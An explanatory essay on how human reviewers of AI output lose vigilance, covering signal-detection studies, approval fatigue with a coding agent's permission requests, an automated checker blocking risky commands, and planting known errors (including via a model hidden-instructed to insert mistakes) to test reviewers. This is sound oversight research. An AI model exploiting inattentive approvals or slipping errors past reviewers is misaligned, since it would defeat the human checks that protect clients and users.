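F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A higher criterion increases *m*, so the lawyer reports only larger overstatements. Lower sensitivity increases *s*, which makes the curve flatter. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of the most flagrant overstatements that she passes. *g* is how often she reports an accurate summary because she is guessing. If λ rose from 2% to 12% during a day, the share of flagrant overstatements she reports would fall from 98% to 88%.

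In 2021, McCarley and Yamani applied this approach to 99 young adults and found a higher criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. Later work has mostly confirmed the first two changes and cast doubt on the third:

- Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses in a replication whose plan they had registered in advance.
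- *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* compared the first and last four minutes of an online task in two experiments, with 102 and 192 people. It found decisive evidence for both changes, but no strong evidence for or against a loss of sensitivity.
- *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different task, and its title names the same two causes.

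The strongest test is in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, where items appeared in moving visual noise at a forced pace of 40 a minute. These conditions should have encouraged a loss of sensitivity, but the paper reports decisive evidence against one. It also attributes an apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified model.

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* still found a drop in d′. People judged 900 items in 18 minutes, and between the first and last blocks d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. (These are standard deviations of the change across people, not units of d′.) Feedback also reduced the rise in the criterion. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the newer models, because lapses can lower ordinary d′, as they did for the lawyer who left half her drafts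 unread.

Lost sensitivity probably accounts for little of the decline in these tasks, so a firm's lawyers may still be able to recognise errors late in the day. They need help to keep their attention on the draft and to keep reporting doubtful cases.

### Practice sets full of errors

If observers raise their criterion because they expected more signals, the size of the decline should depend on how often signals appeared in practice. The psychologists W. P. Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley tested this in experiments published in 1964 and 1967. When signals in the main watch were rare, observers who had practised with frequent signals declined more than those who had practised at the same low rate. Part of the decline found in other laboratories may therefore have come from practice sessions that contained too many signals.

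The 1969 experiment with rows of disks, also by Baddeley and Colquhoun, supports the same conclusion. People raised their criterion as the session went on, and more so when targets were rarer. The change was small, and Klein and Feltmate report that d′ did not change with time.

A firm that trains reviewers on a set where half the drafts are wrong may create the same problem. For a lawyer with a d′ of 2.5 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best criterion on the practice set is 0, and she misses 11% of the errors. If only 2% of real drafts are wrong, her best criterion is 1.56, and she will miss 62% of the errors once she has adjusted. Her practice score is therefore a poor forecast of how many errors she will catch in real work.

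However, practising at the true rate would not make her catch more errors. She would start with a criterion near 1.56 and already miss about 62% of the errors. Her performance would hardly decline because it would start low. If the firm considers a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm, her best criterion at a 2% error rate is 0, the criterion she learned from the error-filled practice set. The firm would then want her to keep that criterion after practice, and the decline in her detection would be a real loss.

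Practice at the true rate is also slow, because at 2% a lawyer would have to read about 1,000 drafts to see 20 errors. A more practical plan is to train her on a set of drafts with many errors, then test her on one with a realistic error rate. Colquhoun and Baddeley's observers were detecting simple signals, so the effect may differ in size for text.

Reviewers may not adjust to a new error rate within one session. If learning a rate takes about four dozen items, as it seems to in baggage screening, someone clearing hundreds of chatbot replies an hour could adjust within minutes, but a lawyer who reviews far fewer items would need days. Her employer might then blame tiredness or complacency for a decline in error detection that began with her training.

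### A long run of news texts

The closest evidence on text comes from *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an online study of AI-written news. Participants rated short texts on two scales, one from machine-written to human-written and one from fake to legitimate. They were not told that language models had written about 98% of the texts. Overall, they could not distinguish the models' writing from people's.

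Participants' accuracy rose during the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when they also answered "fake" more often. Loth and colleagues attribute the rise to learning and the fall to fatigue, and recommend short, focused sessions.

These results are weak evidence for a limit of 30 items. The median participant rated 12 texts and three-quarters rated no more than 22, so the later results come from a minority who chose to continue. Loth and colleagues give no statistical test for the decline. Their published counts are also inconsistent, because they report 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people but say that everyone rated at least five texts, which would require at least 5,270 judgments.

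The rise in "fake" answers is the opposite of the usual vigilance decrement, in which people report less. If tired reviewers of AI drafts behaved this way, they would send back more drafts that were sound. But participants who kept going may have grown more suspicious rather than tired, and the study can't separate the two. A firm also couldn't use a limit based on short news texts to decide how many legal briefs a lawyer can review, since one brief may take longer to read than the whole news session.

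### Tired operators with automatic cues

People can also begin a session tired. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 trained military personnel awake for about 24 hours and had them search sonar scans of the sea floor. An automatic system circled possible targets, but sometimes missed one or circled something harmless. Participants did four sessions, including one without the system while they were still alert.

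| | Alert, with cues | After midnight, with cues | Next morning, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Time to finish | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |
| How well confidence separated hits from false alarms (0.5 = not at all, 1 = perfectly) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Participants found about as many targets after a night without sleep as they had when alert, but their confidence became less reliable as a sign of whether they were right. By the last session, they were more confident in their false alarms than before. They also trusted the system less, although its performance hadn't changed.

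Nobody worked without cues when tired, so we can't tell whether the cues kept tired people from missing targets. Alert participants had a hit rate of 79% both with and without cues, so the cues gave them no measurable benefit. Practice may have offset some of the fatigue, since each person was doing the task for the third or fourth time. Each scan held only five of the main targets, so one miss lowered a person's hit rate by 20 percentage points.

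The experiment tested hours awake, not hours spent reviewing, so its results can't show how long a session should last. They do give firms a reason to be careful with the common practice of having reviewers pass drafts they feel sure about and send the rest to a colleague. A tired reviewer might catch as many errors as usual but choose the wrong drafts for a second look.

### Approval fatigue

An AI agent that asks permission before each action makes its user review many very short items. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper with no original experiment, but one developer has published figures.

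Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove they have stopped reading the requests, because most are probably for safe, routine commands that an attentive user would approve too.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

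Fatigue is one possible reason for the fall. But the first 50 requests also contained no obvious danger, and a run of correct output can reduce checking even without fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

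Session length explains only a small part of the problem. Even early on, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% overall.

Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted. Anthropic was promoting auto mode and does not report how many harmless commands the system would have blocked in this test.

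Anthropic reports that 62% of users have avoided permission requests by either switching the checks off at some point or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can run almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer single steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. They may be using their attention better, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they stopped the right actions.

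### Breaks, rotation and fewer requests

Most of the evidence for changing reviewers' schedules comes from tasks like Mackworth's:

| Choice | Evidence from older monitoring tasks | Evidence from people checking AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter sessions | Detection falls within half an hour | No direct test; testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests |
| Breaks | Breaks of 30 seconds and of half an hour both reduced the decline | No direct test |
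| Rotation between tasks | Indirect, from the half-hour break | A proposal without a test |
| Slower pace | Mixed | No direct test |
| Fewer, weightier approval requests | None | Users reject more plans than single requests, but no experiment has compared the two |

Short breaks take little enough time to try without better evidence. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock hand for jumps and pressed buttons when lights flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer jumps and responded to the lights more slowly as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

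With the figures in Lijo's example, a lawyer spends 12.3 minutes on each draft when 10% of drafts are wrong. Breaks on that schedule would add about 1.2 minutes per draft, and each extra error she caught would save 590 minutes. The breaks would save more time than they take if they raised her hit rate by just over two percentage points. But she could lose more than 30 seconds if a break interrupted her in the middle of a legal argument, so she should take her breaks between sections or drafts.

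Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people to protect their attention and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. Rotation might help if the other work is different enough to give the same relief as a break. A lawyer who switches from reviewing AI drafts to reviewing contracts may get little relief. Training may help less if people don't notice the change. In the sonar study, nearly everyone rated themselves exactly as sleepy after a session of an hour or more as before it. (They may have been right, since the study didn't report whether detection fell within sessions.)

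Pace matters most where a queue delivers items faster than a reviewer would choose. Reviewers who set their own pace have time to reread, but they can also hurry, so a firm should look at the time they spend on each item as well as session length.

Sending users fewer approval requests could help them catch dangerous actions, and not mainly by giving them more rest, because it can raise the share of requests that deserve refusal. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them dangerous, and a checker asks the user to approve only 20. If the checker catches 89% of dangerous actions, about 4.5% of the requests will be dangerous on average, compared with 0.1% if the user had to approve every action. The user then has fewer requests to read and should expect danger more often.

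People may also review more substantial requests more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of single permission requests. However, a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and someone can reject one because she prefers another approach, without finding anything dangerous in it.

Even a careful user can approve dangerous actions that the checker caught. If she refuses half of the dangerous actions it sends her, the two together stop about 45% of all dangerous actions. That is more than three times the testers' hit rate, but the checker would have stopped about 90% by blocking those actions itself. Asking her is worthwhile mainly when the checker would otherwise block many harmless actions that she can recognise as safe.

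## Planting known errors to test and retrain reviewers

A firm can plant known errors in some of the drafts and count how many its reviewers report. This lets it test whether more breaks, a new briefing or better flags help them catch more errors. Its ordinary records aren't enough for this, because they don't include the errors that reviewers miss.

Airports test baggage screeners by adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. After responding, the screener sees a message that the weapon was artificial or that she missed one. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose similar tests for people who use AI in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In their main example, doctors use a language model to draft emails to patients. Perhaps once in a thousand emails, a hidden instruction makes the model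 insert a small but medically important error, and the email system blocks sending during the drill. They compare these drills with phishing simulations, in which companies send their own employees fake scam emails. They report no data, but outline a trial with at least 150 medical students that could show whether drills reduce overreliance.

### Setting up the test

The planted errors should resemble the AI system's real ones in kind and difficulty. A firm could copy errors from its records, but it should include some that were found only after a reviewer had approved the draft, because a test made up only of errors its lawyers had caught would be too easy. Hunter and colleagues show that a model prompted to mislead its user can produce convincing wrong answers automatically. This takes little work, but the errors a model is told to make may differ from those it makes by accident.

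The kind of error planted also matters if the firm hopes planting will make reviewers more alert. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe experiments from 2007 in which Wolfe and colleagues added frequent decoy targets to a search for rare ones. People found more of the rare tools when another tool appeared often. But a water bottle in 44% of the pictures did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Similarly, planting wrong dates may do little to help lawyers find invented citations.

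The firm must then decide how many drafts should contain a planted error. Suppose that 1% of drafts contain a real error and a lawyer reviews ten drafts a day:

| Drafts with a planted error | Drafts with any error | Working days until one lawyer has seen 40 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 4,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 400 |
| 5% | 6% | 80 |
| 20% | 21% | 20 |

If one item in a thousand had a planted error, the test would take about 16 years. At 20%, it would take a month, but the lawyer would soon expect far more errors than usual, and her score would probably overstate how many she catches in normal work. At 1%, ten lawyers could together see 40 planted errors in 40 working days, but the result would apply only to the team as a whole. Anthropic took this approach to the extreme when it tested its coding agent, planting a single dangerous command for each of more than a thousand testers.

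Reviewers can know that the firm plants errors as long as they don't know where. The firm should plant errors in drafts that someone has already checked against the sources, and include other checked drafts without a planted error. Any error reported in the second group is then a false alarm. The firm should count a hit only if the lawyer identifies the planted error itself.

Finally, the firm has to remove the planted errors. It can hold every approved draft until software has checked it against a list of those errors and restored the original text. If the lawyer stopped reading after finding the planted error, someone still needs to review the rest of the draft.

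### What 40 planted errors can show

Suppose a lawyer catches 28 of 40 planted errors, a hit rate of 70%. Chance affects this score, so the firm needs a range of plausible values for her underlying hit rate. If p is the share she caught, n the number of planted errors and z = 1.96, a 95% interval runs between the two values of

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

A reviewer who catches 28 of 40 planted errors (70%) has a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82% for their hit rate. A colleague who catches 34 (85%) has an interval of 71% to 93%. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. Forty planted errors are therefore too few to rank reviewers reliably unless their hit rates differ a lot. Measuring a hit rate of 70% to within five percentage points takes about 320 planted errors.

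Results for each kind of error are even less certain. A lawyer who catches 7 of 10 invented citations could have a true hit rate anywhere from 40% to 89%.

The score also helps the firm estimate how many real errors the lawyer missed. Suppose she catches 70% of planted errors and, over the same period, 21 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to catch, the drafts contained about 30 real errors (21/0.70), so she missed about nine. Given the interval for her hit rate, the number missed could be between about 5 and 17, and chance variation in the number of real errors she caught widens this range. If the real errors were harder to find than the planted ones and she caught only half of them, she missed 21.

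An audit avoids this assumption. Someone else thoroughly checks a random sample of k drafts. If the true error rate is q, the chance that all k are clean is (1 − q)^k. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the auditor finds no errors in 300 drafts, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the auditor finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If the auditor finds none but would catch only 80% of errors, the limit is 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%.

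The firm can sample drafts before review to measure how often the AI makes errors, or after approval to measure how often errors get through review. Lijo recommends auditing finished work without telling the auditor whether the person who produced it used AI.

### Why approvals and confidence are not enough

The rate at which reviewers approve AI output, which many firms already record, is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. Suppose two lawyers each review 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong, and each approves 950. One may have caught 35 errors and raised 15 false alarms, while the other may have caught 5 errors and raised 45 false alarms. A rising approval rate could mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading.

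Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't solve the problem either. Programmers who checked a coding agent's work were highly confident about most of the defects they had missed. Confidence ratings are useful only after a firm has compared them with known answers, which planted errors can provide.

### Doctors reviewing AI suggestions

In *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues reported a test much like a reliance drill. According to the summary in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. Biro and colleagues checked whether the physicians edited out these errors before "sending" the replies. Medical Economics reports that most physicians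 missed critical mistakes.

Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, which is probably much more often than in a working system. Physicians who expected fewer errors might have missed even more of them. But no real patient would receive the replies, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual. Each physician had only four errors to catch, so an individual hit rate could only be a multiple of 25%, and the study is more informative about the group than about any one physician.

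Hunter and colleagues call someone over-reliant only if she follows AI advice on a problem she would have solved better alone, so missing an error isn't always overreliance. To show overreliance, an experimenter needs to know how well comparable doctors answer the same messages without a draft.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then planted 12 wrong ones among the other 40.

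| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions probably helped people too, so wrong ones may not have caused the whole gap between the columns. A wrong suggestion gives the reader a specific answer to accept, so these results may not apply to errors that a reviewer has to find in a long text.

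### Bursts of frequent errors

Planted errors may also make reviewers catch more real ones by raising the error rate they expect. Wolfe and colleagues tested this in another of the 2007 experiments that Chen and Howe describe. People first searched 300 practice luggage X-rays, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 X-rays without feedback, 2% of which contained a target. The experimenters inserted among these ten bursts of 40 X-rays, in which half contained a target and people got feedback.

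People's miss rate was no higher in the 2% stretches than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly made them more willing to report a target (a lower criterion). Later studies with cytologists, who look for cancer cells, and with baggage screeners found that bursts raised sensitivity too. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts can raise sensitivity only in tasks where the rarity of targets had lowered it.

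Bursts require a lot of extra work. The experiment used 200 targets in the bursts to help people find 20 in the rest of the images. The benefit also wears off within a few dozen items.

Chen and Howe therefore tried keeping targets frequent throughout, to see whether planted targets could replace the second reader that Australian breast screening uses. In one condition, two people searched every image, and a third judged the cases on which they disagreed. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was used to search extra images that always contained a target. Only 4% of the ordinary images had a target, but the planted images raised the overall rate to 44%, which takes about 71 planted images for every 100 ordinary ones. The searchers knew about the planted images and their purpose, and got feedback only on the planted ones.

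In the first experiment, people looked for a faint letter T against a noisy background. They spent an average of 22.8 seconds on an image before answering "absent" when there were planted targets, and 13.5 seconds when there were none. Hits and false alarms both appeared to rise with planted targets, but the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. The second experiment used blurred discs that resembled tumours. Hits and false alarms rose again, and sensitivity was about the same in both conditions. Each experiment had only 14 initial searchers, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Chen and Howe had hoped to arrange a clinical trial but concluded they could not recommend one.

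Planting can still be useful. A firm that cares much more about missed errors than needless second looks may want its reviewers to have a lower criterion. The experiments also suggest that the firm can tell reviewers about the planting, since people's criterion fell even though they knew most of the targets were artificial.

### Changing the feedback without changing the work

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a similar idea on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous white blood cells. Two-thirds of the images were ordinary work without feedback, and 20% of these showed a cancerous cell. The other third had known answers, which participants saw after responding. Cancerous cells made up 20% of this feedback set for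 some participants and 50% for others. Some answered yes or no, while others gave the probability that the cell was cancerous.

Participants whose feedback came from a set in which half of the cells were cancerous missed fewer cancerous cells in their ordinary work and raised more false alarms, whichever way they answered. They also saw more cancerous cells overall (30% of all images instead of 20%), so the experiment can't show whether the feedback or the higher overall rate changed their behaviour.

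Epping and colleagues also tried to correct people's answers afterwards. People who systematically understate a risk can still give useful probabilities if someone adjusts them. If p is the stated probability and f(p) the adjusted one, the adjustment is

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here α stretches or compresses the differences between answers, and β moves them all up or down. Items whose correct answers are known determine both values. For example, images to which a group had assigned a probability of around 36% were cancerous about 75% of the time. With α at 1, a β of about 1.67 would turn 36% into 75%. It would also raise every answer above about 16% to more than 50%, so many misses would become hits.

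Epping and colleagues made this adjustment for each person and then, in some cases, again for the average of nine people's answers. These are the results for ordinary images when the feedback set had 20% cancerous cells:

| Source of the answer | Misses |
|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% |
| One person, adjusted probability | 58% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% |
| Nine people, average of individually adjusted probabilities | About 55% |
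| Nine people, the same average adjusted again | About 9% |

Adjusting each person's answers separately made misses more common, probably because someone with weak evidence should rarely give a probability above 50% when only 20% of cells are cancerous. But when nine people all somewhat suspect the same cell, their combined evidence can be strong. A simple average doesn't reflect this, and the second adjustment corrects for it. False alarms were only about 3% after that step, so the gain did not come just from calling more cells cancerous.

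A law firm could ask reviewers for the probability that each draft contains an error and use planted errors to adjust those estimates. It would have to correct for any difference in error rate between the planted set and real drafts. If half of the planted set contains errors but only 20% of real drafts do, the β from the planted set is too high by about 1.39, the difference in log odds between the two rates. But few firms could afford nine reviewers for each draft, so most legal work could not achieve the 9% miss rate.

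Having several reviewers vote does not necessarily solve the problem. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed data from students who knew what share of cells was cancerous but got no feedback during the main task. When the share was 10%, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven people missed slightly more, because a majority is likely to be wrong when most individuals are wrong. Sending a draft back if any reviewer objects would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

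Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of planted items. One has the same error rate as real work and is used to measure performance. The other is used to give feedback, and its error rate is whatever best balances misses and false alarms. A firm that used the second set for both purposes would have the same problem as a firm that judges its reviewers by practice sets full of errors.

The timing of feedback may matter too. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after a block of items had no reliable effect on the criterion shift, unlike feedback after every item. The block result comes from six comparisons in a single publication. A lawyer might therefore learn more from a message right after each planted error than from a monthly score. Also confirming every correct approval could be a mistake, because it would teach her that errors are rare.

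Some experimenters have instead given participants false feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a study by Schwark and others in which people searching for rare targets found more of them after being told that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports benefits from both false feedback and motivation. But in a mammogram task, exaggerating people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. A firm that invented misses would also risk losing its reviewers' trust, while planted errors let it give them true feedback.

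### Training with failures

Experiencing failures can be more effective than being warned about them, but it may help only with similar failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the aid missing faults, while the others were only told that it could fail.

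Participants who had experienced the misses relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors (failing to act because the aid gave no alarm). But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made about as many commission errors (following a wrong recommendation) as the others. With so few participants, a small effect on commission errors could have gone undetected. The results suggest that people learned to distrust only the part of the system they had seen fail.

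*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. That seems too strong for omission errors, which the review counts as a form of automation bias. If the lawyer has an AI checker, her training should include both wrong drafts that it did not flag and drafts where it proposes a wrong correction. If she practises only on the first kind, she might learn to read unflagged drafts closely while still accepting whatever corrections the checker suggests.

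### False alarms, lost trust and escaped plants

If planting errors only lowers reviewers' criterion, they catch more errors but also send back more correct drafts. For example, the lawyer with a d′ of 2.58 and a criterion of 0.76 catches 70% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. If planting lowers her criterion to 0.40, her hit rate rises to 81% and her false-alarm rate to 4.5%. For each extra error she catches, she sends back about four more correct drafts if 5% of real drafts are wrong, and about 22 more if 1% are.

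Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, perhaps because the firm reuses the same few invented cases or always plants errors in the final paragraph. Their scores then rise, but they miss as many real errors as before. Suppose the lawyer catches 90% of planted errors but only 70% of real ones. If she catches 21 real errors, the firm will estimate that she missed about two, when the number is closer to nine. The firm can test whether reviewers recognise planted errors by showing them pairs of errors, one real and one planted, and asking which is planted. Someone who picks correctly in 28 of 40 pairs is probably not guessing, since the interval of 55% to 82% excludes 50%.

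Drills can also harm morale. Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious about being tricked at any moment, grow too sceptical of good AI output, or turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining the purpose after each drill and giving people who miss an error a simple warning first, then training if the problem continues. Even the warning should not treat a single miss as strong evidence of poor reviewing, because a reviewer who catches 90% of errors has a 65% chance of missing at least one error in ten drills.

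The most serious risk is that a planted error reaches a client, which a law firm would find hard to explain to a court. Suppose a firm plants errors in 500 of 10,000 drafts, while another 100 contain real errors, and that this raises the share of errors its lawyers catch from 70% to 80%. They catch ten more real errors but miss 100 planted ones. If the firm then fails to remove 1% of those 100, one reaches a client. If it fails to remove 10%, ten do, which cancels out the gain.

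Hunter and colleagues suggest letting doctors suspend drills when an email is urgent. Where no planted error can be allowed to escape, as in nuclear command, they would run drills only in a separate training environment, although people may behave differently there. A law firm could likewise keep planted errors out of drafts due in court that day and test its lawyers on copies of briefs from closed cases.
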